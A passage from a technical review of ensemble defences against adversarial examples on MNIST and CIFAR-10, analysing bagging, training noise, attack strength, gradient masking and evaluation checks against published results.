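Strauss and colleagues used random initial weights in all four kinds of ensemble, so the ensemble that varied only those weights is a control for the others. Any gain from bagging over this control must come from resampling or from chance in training.

Resampling added 12.0 points on MNIST and 2.7 on CIFAR-10. Individual bagged networks were barely more robust than ordinary ones, at 40.5% against 37.9% on MNIST and 18.2% against 17.8% on CIFAR-10. Most of the gain therefore appeared only when the networks voted, as one would expect if resampling made them fail on different images. This is the paper's best evidence for bagging itself, but the effect on CIFAR-10 is small. With 10,000 test images, 2.7 points is too large a gain to attribute to the choice of images. It could still reflect chance in training one set of ten networks, since the paper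 gives only one figure per condition and no spread over repeated runs.

Most of the benefit of training noise, by contrast, was already present in a single network. Under FGSM, the noise ensemble beat the control by 25.3 points on MNIST, and a single noise-trained network beat a single ordinary one by 18.0. On CIFAR-10 the differences were 14.0 and 11.9. The gap between single networks was larger still under BIM, where a noise-trained MNIST network kept 54.3% accuracy and an ordinary one 9.1%. Strauss and colleagues suggested that noise may make every classifier more robust before any vote, but one reviewer complained that they did not investigate this further.

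On CIFAR-10, voting helped about equally with each method. Going from one network to ten added 15.2 points with different initial weights, 17.5 with bagging and 17.4 with noise. Part of this apparent benefit may come from a weaker attack on the ensemble, because the attacker had the exact gradient for a single network but only the mean of the loss gradients for ten.

Noise also had a cost. The CIFAR-10 noise ensemble labelled 76.9% of unaltered images correctly, fewer than one ordinary network. For this reason Strauss and colleagues told the reviewers that they considered bagging the better method, since in practice most inputs are unaltered. Their figures support this for CIFAR-10. If a share $p$ of all inputs is under FGSM attack, the two ensembles have equal overall accuracy when

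$$84.15(1-p) + 35.71p = 76.87(1-p) + 47.07p,$$

which gives $p \approx 0.39$. Noise would be the better choice only if the attacker altered more than 39% of the inputs. On MNIST, where noise costs almost nothing, the same calculation gives about 0.5%.

The finding that noise helps single networks contradicts earlier tests by Goodfellow and colleagues, which used non-Gaussian noise. The noise level is not reported, so it is impossible to tell whether noise strength explains the difference.

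### An iterated attack that became weaker

BIM produced a much stranger pattern. The next table gives accuracy in per cent, first for single networks attacked using their own gradient, then for the ensembles attacked using one member's gradient or the mean gradient.

| | MNIST, one network | MNIST, ten, one gradient | MNIST, ten, mean gradient | CIFAR-10, one network | CIFAR-10, ten, one gradient | CIFAR-10, ten, mean gradient |
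|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 9.1 | 65.2 | 88.8 | 11.9 | 52.3 | 68.3 |
| Architectures | 5.8 | 66.6 | 90.8 | 11.4 | 52.6 | 67.7 |
| Bagging | 11.1 | 70.7 | 92.3 | 12.8 | 56.2 | 71.7 |
| Training noise | 54.3 | 91.5 | 97.7 | 30.8 | 67.4 | 72.8 |

In every row, the attack did less damage when it used all ten gradients than when it used one. Against the CIFAR-10 noise ensemble, using all ten lowered accuracy only from 76.9% to 72.8%. With FGSM, as one would expect, the mean gradient did more damage than one member's gradient. On MNIST with different initial weights, for example, the mean gradient reduced accuracy to 45.2%, compared with 61.0% for one member's gradient.

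Strauss and colleagues called the BIM result surprising. They suggested that each member's gradient may point towards a different local maximum of the loss, so that the members' contributions block one another over several steps. FGSM takes only one step, which would explain why it was not affected.

The settings of the attack made it especially sensitive to such blocking. On MNIST, BIM took eight steps of $\alpha = 0.025$ within a budget of $\varepsilon = 0.2$, and on CIFAR-10 each of these sizes was a tenth as large. The eight steps add up to exactly the budget, so a pixel reaches the edge only if all eight go the same way. If $r$ of them go the opposite way to the rest, the pixel ends at a distance of

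$$|8-2r|\,\alpha = \left|1 - \frac{r}{4}\right|\varepsilon$$

from its original value. One reversal leaves it at 75% of the budget, two leave it at 50%, and with four it ends where it began. If the signs were completely random, the average distance would be 27% of the budget. An attack whose steps keep reversing therefore tests a much smaller perturbation than its nominal budget suggests.

BIM also had a smaller budget than FGSM, 0.2 rather than 0.3 on MNIST and 0.02 rather than 0.03 on CIFAR-10. It was still far stronger against a single ordinary MNIST network, reducing accuracy to 9.1%, compared with 37.9% for FGSM. Against the ensemble of ten such networks, using the mean gradient, BIM was far weaker, reducing accuracy only to 88.8%, compared with 45.2% for FGSM. The smaller budget cannot explain this reversal, because BIM had the same budget when it attacked the single network.

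The comparison between the two gradients is even clearer, because both BIM attacks had the same budget. An attacker who knows all ten gradients can ignore nine of them, so knowing more cannot make the best attack weaker. If using all ten gradients leaves 88.8% accuracy and using one leaves 65.2%, the attack with ten has failed to find perturbations that exist. Strauss and colleagues nevertheless described the higher figures as evidence that the ensembles were even more robust to this attack.

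One reviewer suspected that eight steps were too few and asked for more. Strauss and colleagues agreed that more steps would strengthen the attack somewhat, but said that they would take considerably more computation and that some settings had to be chosen. They added that clipping to the budget might be why more steps had no major effect. The eight steps in their experiments could never carry a pixel past the edge of the budget. With more steps, clipping would stop pixels already at the edge, but pixels that had reversed direction along the way would still have room to move.

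### Which figures can serve as bounds

The lowest accuracy under any attack at a given budget is the tightest upper bound on robust accuracy. For the ensembles, the lowest figures come from BIM with one member's gradient at the smaller budget and from FGSM with the mean gradient at the larger one. On MNIST, robust accuracy is therefore at most 65.2% at a budget of 0.2 and 45.2% at 0.3 with different initial weights, 70.7% and 57.2% with bagging, and 91.5% and 70.4% with training noise.

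On CIFAR-10, the corresponding limits at budgets of 0.02 and 0.03 are 52.3% and 33.0% for different initial weights, 56.2% and 35.7% for bagging, and 67.4% and 47.1% for noise. The high figures from BIM with the mean gradient do not tighten any of these limits.

Results for the single networks suggest that the bounds are loose. Every perturbation within a budget of 0.2 is also within a budget of 0.3, so robust accuracy cannot rise as the budget grows. An ordinary MNIST network has 9.1% accuracy under BIM at 0.2, so its robust accuracy at 0.3 is at most 9.1%. Its accuracy under FGSM at 0.3 is 37.9%, which overstates its robust accuracy by at least 28.8 points. The ensemble's 45.2% was also measured with FGSM, and the paper reports no effective iterated attack on the ensemble that could tighten this bound.

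Even the attacks that Strauss and colleagues ran could give a tighter bound if combined, because different attacks may succeed on different images. Within a budget of 0.3, three of the attacks on the MNIST ensemble with different initial weights left 45.2%, 61.0% and 65.2% of images correctly classified. Depending on how much the attacks' successes overlapped, anywhere from none to 45.2% of the images would survive all three, but the paper does not give results image by image. A white-box attacker could also try the gradient of each of the ten members in turn and keep whichever perturbation worked.

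The attacks that used one member's gradient also measure how well perturbations transfer from that member to the whole ensemble. In the MNIST ensemble of ten networks with different initial weights, perturbations aimed at one network made the combined vote wrong on about 35% of images. One of the reviewers concluded that an attacker could mislead the ensemble by targeting a single member.

### The comparison with other defences

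Two of the three reviewers objected that the first version of the paper did not compare ensembles with any other defence. Strauss and colleagues added a comparison with adversarial training and defensive distillation, and one reviewer raised their score in response.

Their adversarial training minimised an equal mixture of the loss on the original image and the loss after one FGSM step:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}L(\theta,x,y) + \tfrac{1}{2}L\big(\theta,\; x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)),\; y\big).$$

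Defensive distillation trains one network, the teacher, and then trains another on the teacher's output probabilities instead of the original labels. A temperature $T$ makes these probabilities less extreme. If the teacher gives class $i$ the score $z_i$, the softened probability is

$$\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

and Strauss and colleagues set $T = 10$.

They reported that a bagged ensemble was more accurate than a single network defended by adversarial training or distillation, on unaltered images and under all the attacks they considered. Adding adversarial training to the ensemble could make it more robust, usually with some loss of accuracy on unaltered images. Adding distillation showed no such tendency.

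This is weaker support for bagging than it appears. The experiment compared ten networks with one, so the benefit of the training method cannot be separated from that of the additional networks. The attacks also used the exact gradient of the single network but had no equally good gradient for the ensemble. The adversarial training used only one step, although Mądry and colleagues had already introduced a version with multi-step PGD. Tramèr and colleagues found that a network trained on single-step perturbations can remain vulnerable to perturbations computed on another network.

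*Strength in Numbers* (Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues, 2018) later found the opposite ranking. Like the earlier experiment, it gave the original and perturbed images equal weight, but it used seven attack steps in training. Its single CIFAR-10 network kept 44% accuracy after 500 steps of PGD, while the accuracy of an ordinary ensemble of two networks fell from 52% after five steps to 2% after 500.

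Distillation was an even weaker baseline. Liang and Samavi (2020) explain in *Towards Robust Deep Learning with Ensemble Networks and Noisy Layers* that the high temperature had protected networks by shrinking the gradients that attackers followed. Carlini and Wagner got around this in 2017 by using the scores $z_i$ directly. Distillation had thus worked largely by gradient masking, so beating it under FGSM and BIM is little evidence of robust accuracy.

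The ICLR reviewers' final scores were 7, 5 and 4 out of 10, and the meta-review was negative. The meta-reviewer wrote that the paper added little to existing work on ensemble adversarial training, covered only MNIST and CIFAR-10, and had shortcomings in its experiments. The criticism of the experiments was justified, but the complaint about novelty was less so, because Tramèr and colleagues had used several networks to generate perturbations for training one classifier, whereas Strauss and colleagues used several networks to make the prediction. Another suggestion from the reviews was to measure how correlated the ensemble members were and whether this affected robustness. Strauss and colleagues thought this worthwhile but outside their paper's scope.

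In their conclusion, Strauss and colleagues acknowledged testing only "simple attack scenarios" and claimed greater robustness only against certain attacks, though they expected that ensembles might help against others. The evidence that ensembles improve accuracy on unaltered images is much stronger. Ten ordinary CIFAR-10 networks together reached 84.5% accuracy, compared with 79.8% for one, but each prediction took ten times as much computation.

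### The untested combination

A complete test of bagging with Gaussian noise would compare four ensembles of the same size: one with resampling alone, one with noise alone, one with both, and one with neither. Strauss and colleagues tested all but the ensemble with both. The literature seems to contain no direct test of the combination against ordinary adversarial perturbations.

If the gains from resampling and noise added up, a rough guess from their figures is that a combined ensemble would be about 82% accurate under FGSM on MNIST and about 50% on CIFAR-10, compared with 70% and 47% for noise alone. The true gains could be smaller, since resampling and noise both make the training sets differ, and adding one may help less when the other is already used. The guess also has every weakness of the FGSM test it is based on.

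Liang and Samavi came close to testing an extreme form of resampling. They trained 50 MNIST networks on 1,100 images each, with no image shared between networks, and took a majority vote. The networks also differed in softmax temperature. They were attacked with Carlini and Wagner's method, which searches for the smallest perturbation that makes a network choose a particular wrong label. When the perturbation was aimed at a single network, the vote stayed correct in 90.5% of 6,750 cases.

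They then added together perturbations aimed at several networks. The vote was correct in 66.3% of cases when two networks were targeted, but in only 22.2% when three were. That is barely above the 21.9% average for a single network, so the other 47 members gave almost no protection. Separate training data did not prevent shared errors here.

However, the test was small, with 20 original images in the version with three perturbations, and the attack had no fixed budget. When the vote moved to the attacker's chosen label, the combined perturbation averaged 30% of the image's own $\ell_2$ size. On CIFAR-10, where all 50 networks had the same training images, the vote was still correct in 88.9% of cases against three combined perturbations. The combined perturbations were much smaller there, averaging about 4% of the image's size when the vote was correct. The difference in results between the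 two data sets may therefore be due more to the size of the perturbations than to the training data.

Liang and Samavi added Gaussian noise only at prediction time. They avoided it in training because a network that learns to keep its answer constant around each training image may ignore changes that matter. An attacker could then alter an image enough to change its correct label, while the network still gives the old one. Robust accuracy is usually defined on the assumption that the correct label stays the same for every perturbation within the budget, so it does not count this as an error.

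Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, combined bagging with Gaussian noise. They drew bootstrap samples, added noise to the images in each, and trained 10,000 classifiers for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10. But their certificates are for an attacker who tampers with the training data, in some versions together with the test image. Without any tampering, bagging alone was always more accurate than bagging with noise. How best to balance resampling and noise is still an open question, and Rose and Oprea write that they do not understand the trade-off very well.

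## 2017–2018: attacks aimed at the whole ensemble

An attacker who knows every member of an ensemble can attack them all together. An ensemble that averages its members' output probabilities is a single differentiable function of the input, so an adaptive attacker computes the loss of the averaged output and follows its gradient. Strauss and colleagues instead followed the mean of the ten members' separate loss gradients, which can point in a different direction.

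### The gradient of an averaged prediction

Let $p_b$ be the probability that member $b$ assigns to the correct label. The member's own loss is $L_b = -\log p_b$, and differentiating it gives $\nabla L_b = -\nabla p_b/p_b$, or equivalently $\nabla p_b = -p_b \nabla L_b$. An ensemble of $B$ members assigns the correct label the mean probability $\bar p = \frac{1}{B}\sum_b p_b$. The gradient of the ensemble's loss is then

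$$\nabla(-\log \bar p) = -\frac{\sum_b \nabla p_b}{\sum_c p_c} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} w_b\,\nabla L_b, \qquad w_b = \frac{p_b}{\sum_c p_c}.$$

This gradient is a weighted mean of the members' loss gradients, with each member weighted by its share of the remaining correct-class probability. A member whose probability has fallen to 0.01 adds almost nothing to the average probability, so the attacker gains very little by lowering it further. The member's own loss still rises without limit as its probability approaches zero, and the plain mean of the loss gradients does not account for this difference between a member's loss and its effect on the average.

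Consider an ensemble with two members, A and B, and two labels. Member $b$ gives the correct label a probability of $p_b = 1/(1+e^{-z_b})$, where the logit $z_b$ is its score for the correct label minus its score for the wrong one. The gradient of its loss is $\nabla L_b = -(1-p_b)\nabla z_b$. Suppose that A gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, B gives it only 0.1, and their logits are equally steep.

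| | Member A | Member B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct label | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Weight of its logit slope in the mean of the loss gradients, $(1-p_b)/2$ | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Weight of its logit slope in the ensemble's gradient, $w_b(1-p_b)$ | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Averaging the loss gradients gives member B, which is already wrong, nine times the weight of member A, which the attacker has not yet fooled. The ensemble's own gradient weights them equally.

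With three members, the mean of their loss gradients can point in the wrong direction. Suppose two members give the correct label a probability of 0.8 and the third gives it 0.01. The average is 0.54, so the ensemble is still right. Suppose also that brightening a certain pixel lowers the first two logits and raises the third, all at the same rate. In the mean gradient, the third member outweighs the other two by 0.99 to 0.40, so the attacker darkens the pixel and makes the two correct members more confident. The ensemble's own gradient weights each member in proportion to $p_b(1-p_b)$, which favours brightening the pixel by 0.32 to 0.01. An attacker using FGSM or BIM with the mean gradient would therefore take a full step in the wrong direction.

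This might explain why BIM did less damage in the 2017 experiments when it used all ten gradients than when it used one. On an unaltered image, most members give the correct label a probability close to 1, so the weights $w_b$ are nearly equal and the mean gradient is close to the correct one. FGSM takes its only step from this image. BIM takes seven more steps, and by then some members may be wrong while others are still right.

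This explanation is untested and incomplete. An attack that concentrates on a few fooled members should still do about as well as one that uses a single member's gradient, but this attack did much worse. For the explanation to account for that, the favoured members would probably also have to change from step to step, so that pixels reversed direction and ended well inside the budget. Repeating the same eight-step attack with the weights $w_b$ in place of $1/10$ would test this directly.

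### Combinations of detectors and specialists

Shortly before Strauss and colleagues published their proposal, He and colleagues asked whether several weak defences make a strong one. They attacked three combinations. Two were detectors, which try to recognise and reject perturbed inputs, and the third was an ensemble of specialists. None was a bagged ensemble, but all were built in the same hope as one, that an attacker cannot fool every component at once.

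The attacks had no fixed budget. They searched for the smallest successful perturbation by minimising

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\,J(F(x'),y),$$

where $F(x')$ stands for the network's scores for the perturbed image, $J$ is a penalty that falls as the attack comes closer to success, and $c$ sets the balance between the two terms. He and colleagues drew 100 test images at random, dropped those that the network already misclassified, and spent up to three minutes on each perturbation.

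Feature squeezing runs one classifier on the original image, on a copy with fewer colour levels and on a copy smoothed with a median filter. It rejects the image if the three sets of output probabilities differ too much. Its inventors reported 99.74% detection accuracy on MNIST against an attacker who did not know about the defence. Reducing the colour levels removes the gradient, so He and colleagues optimised their attack against the original and smoothed versions only, and checked each intermediate image against the complete detector.

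The specialists+1 ensemble has one classifier for all ten MNIST digits and 20 specialists, each trained on a subset of the digits. When all the classifiers that can output a given digit agree on it, the system averages their outputs. Otherwise it averages all 21, which tends to give low confidence and so mark the image as suspicious. The attack targeted a randomly chosen wrong digit and added up the losses of every classifier that could output it. A perturbation counted as a success only if the system's confidence in the wrong digit was above 0.9997, the average for unaltered images.

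The last combination consisted of three separately developed detectors for CIFAR-10, and rejected an image if any of them flagged it. He et al. combined the classifier and detectors into a single network with an eleventh class, "adversarial", which scores highest whenever a detector flags the image. Any perturbation that makes this network output a wrong label from the original ten therefore evades all three detectors.

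All these attacks succeeded on every image tested. The table gives the average $\ell_2$ size of the perturbations, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Defence | Data | No defence | Strongest component | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | MNIST | 1.38 | 3.86 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.945 | 0.601 |
| Specialists+1 | MNIST | 3.65 | not reported | 3.87 |
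| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | not reported | 0.18 |

For feature squeezing on MNIST, fooling the combination required perturbations of size 4.76, 23% larger than for colour reduction alone. He and colleagues describe these perturbations as still very small, which is debatable. A size of 4.76 equals turning about 23 of the 784 pixels from fully black to fully white, compared with about two pixels for the undefended network. It is still well below 8.4, the maximum size on the same images under the $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3 that Strauss and colleagues used for FGSM.

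On CIFAR-10 the combination appears weaker than one of its own components, probably because of a flaw in the search for adversarial images. An image that evades the combined detector produces similar outputs in all three branches, so it will nearly always fool the colour-reduced branch too. The attack on colour reduction alone probably missed smaller perturbations. The figures in the table are all upper bounds on the perturbation an attacker needs.

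The specialists are the closest of the three to a voting ensemble, and they increased the perturbation size by only 6%. He and colleagues had reported an 81% increase in an earlier version of the paper. That figure matches a comparison with the undefended network's perturbation size of 1.38, for which any wrong label counted as success, whereas the attack on the ensemble had to produce a chosen label. The later comparison used the same kind of target for both and required high confidence from both.

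Summing the members' losses worked in the attack by He et al., so summing alone cannot explain the weak BIM results of Strauss et al. The attack by He et al. used a penalty on the scores rather than the usual training loss, and its optimiser, unlike BIM, could take many steps of varying size.

He and colleagues made perturbations that evaded one detector and tested them on the other two, to see why the three gave so little protection together. Perturbations made against either of the two stronger detectors also evaded the weakest more than 90% of the time, so the weakest added little to the stronger two. Between the two stronger detectors, perturbations transferred 43% of the time in one direction and 51% in the other. Those made against the weakest detector evaded the others only about 20% of the time.

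The detectors' rule is stricter than a majority vote, because any one detector can reject the image. Against a majority vote, an attacker needs to fool only enough members to change the outcome. Voting therefore lacks the advantage these defences gained by requiring unanimity, but this doesn't show that bagged classifiers are easier to attack, because classifiers and detectors are different components.

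### Ordinary ensembles under long attacks

Grefenstette and colleagues, at DeepMind, tested ensembles that average the probabilities of ordinary classifiers. They cited Strauss and colleagues' proposal and wrote that stronger attackers could defeat such ensembles. Their main attack treated the ensemble as one differentiable model, so it used the correct gradient derived above.

The ensembles were mostly pairs of large neural networks (Wide ResNets) trained on CIFAR-10. The members differed only in their random initial weights, with no resampling or training noise, so the results concern only the effect of voting. Grefenstette and colleagues mentioned bootstrap samples as another way to make members differ but considered different initial weights sufficient.

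Their version of PGD replaced the usual sign steps with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the size of each step. The $\ell_\infty$ budget was 8/255, close to the 0.03 that Strauss and colleagues used for FGSM. A separate test attacked the target with perturbations made in advance against two other networks. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| | No attack | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 500 steps | Transferred |
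|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 95 | 9 | 4 | 26 |
| Two ordinary networks | 95 | 38 | 2 | 22 |
| One adversarially trained network | 84 | 45 | 44 | 81 |
| One wider adversarially trained network | 85 | 47 | 47 | 84 |
| Two networks, adversarially trained separately | not reported | not reported | 47 | not reported |
| Two networks, adversarially trained together | 87 | 52 | 52 | 85 |

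After 20 attack steps, the ordinary pair seemed four times as robust as one ordinary network. After 500 steps, the pair had 2% accuracy and the single network had 4%, so the apparent benefit of voting was gone. These figures come from the point in training when each model did best against a weak attack. At the end of training, the ordinary pair kept 30% accuracy after 20 attack steps. Grefenstette and colleagues also found that ordinary networks sometimes regained some apparent robustness to short attacks during training, then lost it again.

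Twenty steps is more than twice as many as Strauss and colleagues used for BIM. The comparison is indirect because they used ten small networks instead of two large ones, but it makes their high BIM accuracies even less credible as estimates of robust accuracy. An ordinary ensemble can withstand a moderately long attack that uses the correct gradient and still have almost no robust accuracy.

Adversarial training gave much better results, especially when the networks were trained together. Two networks trained separately and then averaged kept 47% accuracy, three points more than one such network and the same as one wider network with about as many parameters as the pair. Training the two together raised accuracy to 52%. Each step of joint training attacks the ensemble's average prediction, then updates both networks to lower that average's loss on the original and perturbed images. When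 the attack used 500 sign steps instead of Adam, accuracy was 46% for one network, 49% for the separate pair and 55% for the joint pair.

Joint training does not make each member robust. Grefenstette and colleagues also trained four networks together and attacked them individually. The members' accuracy ranged from 49.0% to 79.1% on unaltered images and from 23.7% to 43.9% under attack, while the ensemble reached 87.6% on unaltered images and 49.7% under attack. They suggested that each member may be more confident on the images where it is robust, which would give it more weight in the average for those images, but they did not investigate this.

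They were aware that the better figures might come from gradient masking. Each member converts its scores into probabilities before the averaging, and this conversion, the softmax, flattens out when a member is very confident. They therefore tried an attack on the raw scores. If $Z_t$ is a member's score for the correct label $t$, the margin

$$Z_t - \max_{i \ne t} Z_i$$

is negative exactly when the member is wrong. Lowering the mean margin of the four members worked better than lowering the largest margin, and slightly better than attacking a randomly chosen member at each step. It also produced the 49.7% figure. Its effect levelled off after about 100 steps. Averaging the raw scores of the same four networks, which removes the softmax from the defence altogether, gave a similar accuracy under attack of 48.7%.

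These experiments also bear on the untested explanation for the weak BIM attack. With two labels, the margin is the logit $z_b$, so attacking the mean margin gives equal weight to members with equally steep slopes, whether or not they are already wrong. This attack's success is consistent with the idea that the usual loss misdirects effort towards members the attacker has already fooled. But Grefenstette and colleagues also tried clipping each member's loss, which limits the effort spent on any one member, and this weakened the attack, perhaps because fooled members recover when the attacker stops pushing them. Both results come from an adversarially trained ensemble, so they may not carry over to an ordinary one.

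### Exact attacks on bagged trees

Before the 2017 proposal, Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph had attacked random forests, which are bagged decision trees, in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (2015). A forest's output changes only when a pixel crosses one of the trees' thresholds, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and gradient-based attacks fail.

The same property makes an exact attack possible. For a classifier with two labels, the ensemble's score is a sum over its trees,

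$$f(x') = \sum_{T}\sum_{\ell \in T} v_\ell\,\mathbf{1}[x' \text{ reaches leaf } \ell],$$

where a leaf $\ell$ is an endpoint of a tree and $v_\ell$ is the value stored there. The sign of $f$ gives the label. If the original image has a negative score, the attacker needs the nearest $x'$ with $f(x') \ge 0$. Only the position of each pixel relative to the thresholds matters, so Kantchelian and colleagues wrote the search as follows.

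1. For every threshold on every pixel, introduce a yes-or-no variable for whether the pixel lies below it.
2. For every leaf, introduce a variable for whether the input reaches it.
3. Add constraints that make the answers consistent. A pixel below 0.3 must also be below 0.5, for example, and the input must reach exactly one leaf in each tree.
4. Require the total score to change sign, and minimise the distance from the original image.

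This is a mixed integer linear program, for which good commercial solvers exist. Kantchelian and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Their solver took between a few seconds and 30 minutes per image for an early set of models. When it finishes, it returns the smallest perturbation that changes the label, not just a bound on its size.

Kantchelian and colleagues tested the attack on the MNIST digits 2 and 6, using 100 images that all their models classified correctly. The random forest had 80 trees and an error rate of 0.20% on unaltered images, which tied for the lowest. The 1,000 boosted trees, trained one after another so that each corrects the errors of those before it, had an error rate of 0.25%. Both tree ensembles ranked lowest for robustness under all four measures of perturbation size, which were the number of changed pixels, the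 sum of the changes, the $\ell_2$ norm and the $\ell_\infty$ norm. In the first version of the paper, the median image needed changes to only 8 of its 784 pixels to fool the boosted trees.

The ranking mixes exact and approximate results. The solver could not be used on a neural network or a kernel support vector machine, so Kantchelian and colleagues relied on approximate attacks that may have missed smaller perturbations. They did find exact solutions for two linear classifiers and for a model that combines 60 linear ones, and the trees were less robust than these as well. The experiment shows that a bagged ensemble can be very accurate and still very easy to fool, but it did not test a decision tree on its own, so it cannot show whether bagging made the trees more or less robust.

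Kantchelian and colleagues then hardened the boosted trees with a form of adversarial training. Before adding each tree, they changed up to 28 pixels in every training image to fool the current ensemble, and added the results to the training data with their correct labels. After 1,000 rounds, the ensemble had been trained on more than 11 million perturbed images. An attacker had to change more pixels to fool it than to fool any other model in the comparison, but this result is again only a bound, because the solver could not finish within a day. Under the other three measures of perturbation, the hardened trees were less robust than the original ones.

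Later work also changed how the trees are trained instead of relying on the vote. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, developed a robust training method mainly for boosted trees and released an implementation of the exact attack to test it. Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2019), in *Treant*, built each tree by minimising, at every step, the loss under the attacks allowed by a formal model of the attacker. They reported ensembles that were accurate and almost unaffected by such attacks on three public data sets.

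### Checking for gradient masking

Exact attacks are impractical for ensembles of large neural networks, so an evaluator has to check whether an approximate attack is working. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defences from ICLR 2018. Seven relied on gradients that were missing, random or otherwise useless to an attacker. New attacks, using 100 to 10,000 steps, broke six of the seven completely and the seventh partly.

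Its five warning signs, together with its techniques for recovering a useful gradient, give a short test procedure for an ensemble.

1. Attack the rule that the ensemble actually uses. Follow the gradient of $-\log \bar p$, and for a majority vote check the result against the label count. If the ensemble makes random choices at prediction time, average the gradient over many draws.
2. Compare the iterated attack with a single-step attack at the same budget. If the single step does more damage, the iterated attack is probably stuck.
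3. Compare the white-box attack with attacks that use less information, such as perturbations made against one member or against an unrelated network. None of these should do better.
4. Increase the budget. Accuracy should keep falling, and should reach zero when there is no limit.
5. Where the attack fails, try at least 100,000 random points within the budget. If any of them fools the ensemble, the attack has missed it.

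Grefenstette and colleagues also tested the number of steps in their supplementary attacks, doubling it until accuracy stopped falling. The fourth check has a useful intermediate point at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.5. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker with this budget can turn every image the same uniform grey. The ensemble must then give every image the same label, so its robust accuracy on ten equally common classes is at most 10%.

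The BIM results of Strauss and colleagues fail the third check, since one member's gradient did more damage than that of all ten. The result for the ordinary pair of networks after 20 steps of PGD also fails, because the white-box attack left 38% accuracy while perturbations transferred from other networks left only 22%. That comparison would have shown that 20 steps were too few, even without the 500-step attack.

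Passing every check still doesn't prove that a defence works, because the defender would have to show that no attack succeeds. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* calls the items on its checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient" and warns against following them without considering the particular defence. It also notes that re-implementing the ICLR defences took five times as long as evaluating them, which is a strong reason to publish the code and the trained networks.

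Standardised attacks have since made part of this work easier. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) proposes a set of different attacks that need no tuning. Combining them tightens the bound on robust accuracy, and evaluators no longer have to choose settings such as the step size, which made the BIM tests of 2017 so hard to interpret. But a standard set is not designed for any particular defence, and a majority vote or random choice of members can still defeat its gradient-based attacks, so evaluators still need an adaptive attack as well.

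Researchers still propose noisy ensembles without these checks. In *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors*, Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues (2026) trained ten classifiers on different subsets of the input features, added Gaussian noise to the training data, and chose about a third of the classifiers at random for each prediction. They tested the method on 600 artificial data points with ten features each, using an attack that used only the predicted labels. The attack's success rate was 100% against a single support vector machine and 32.5% against the ensemble. Against the ensemble trained without noise, the rate was 36.8%, so most of the apparent protection did not depend on noise.

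The attack was a search method designed for classifiers in which one class occupies a convex region, which need not be true of this kind of ensemble. Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues state no limit on the size of the perturbation. Without one, an attack should always succeed, because the ensemble assigns some inputs to the other class, so a success rate of 32.5% suggests that the search was failing. They also found that the ensemble took more queries to fool than the single classifier in 78% of cases, but this measures how many queries one search method needs and is little evidence of robust accuracy. They did not test a white-box attacker or an attack designed for the ensemble.

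## From 2019: why members fail together, and training them to differ

Averaging several networks cancels the weaknesses that belong to only one of them and leaves those that all of them share. This explains why members that look quite different can still fail together. From 2019, researchers tried to reduce the shared weaknesses by adding terms to the training loss that penalise similarity between members. Most of the robust accuracy they claimed disappeared under stronger attacks.

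### Shared and private weaknesses in a linear model

Suppose that member $i$ gives an input $x$ the score $w_i \cdot x$ and takes the sign of the score as its label. Write its weights as $w_i = u + v_i$, where $u$ is common to all $N$ members and $v_i$ is private to one. Let every member place the input on the correct side with the same margin $m$, and let the private parts have length $s$ and be orthogonal to $u$ and to each other. The average of the members is then a linear classifier with weights

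$$\bar w = u + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i, \qquad |\bar w|^2 = |u|^2 + \frac{s^2}{N}.$$

The shortest $\ell_2$ perturbation that takes an input to the boundary of a linear classifier has a length equal to the margin divided by the length of the weights. For the ensemble this is

$$d_N = \frac{m}{\sqrt{|u|^2 + s^2/N}}.$$

With $|u| = 1$ and $s = 3$, the distance is $0.32m$ for one member, $0.73m$ for ten and only $0.88m$ for thirty. It never exceeds $m$, because averaging removes the private part of the weakness but not the shared part. Whether a distance of $m$ is enough depends on the attacker's budget.

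This is the variance formula for averaged predictors in another form. If $\rho = |u|^2/(|u|^2+s^2)$ is the cosine similarity between two members' weights, then

$$|\bar w|^2 = (|u|^2+s^2)\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{N}\right).$$

In the example $\rho$ is only 0.1, so the members look very different. The smallest perturbation that fools one of them reduces another's margin by only 10%. An attacker who perturbs the input along one member's weights needs a length of $1.66m$ to fool the average of all ten, while a white-box attacker who perturbs it along $\bar w$ needs only $0.73m$. Weak transfer between members is therefore poor evidence that an ensemble can withstand an attack on all of them at once.

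In this model, a majority vote is easier to attack than an average, because the attacker only has to fool just over half of the members. The shortest perturbation that reaches the boundaries of $k$ chosen members has length $m/\sqrt{|u|^2+s^2/k}$. With eleven members, the attacker needs to fool six, which takes a perturbation of length $0.63m$, compared with $0.74m$ for the average of all eleven.

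Averaging gives a limited gain even when the members have nothing in common. If their weight vectors are orthogonal and equal in length, it multiplies the distance by $\sqrt{N}$, or about 1.7 for three members. Real networks are not linear, and the weaknesses they don't share are not exactly orthogonal, so these figures illustrate the mechanism but do not predict the gain for any particular ensemble.

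### How large the shared part is

Transfer of adversarial perturbations between separately trained networks gives a rough measure of what the networks share. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, built a target ensemble of five networks and a surrogate ensemble with the same architecture and training data. They computed perturbations on the surrogate, without using the target's parameters, and applied them to the target. On CIFAR-10, with ResNet-20 networks and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.03, the target's accuracy fell from 88.9% to 8.6% under the most successful attack.

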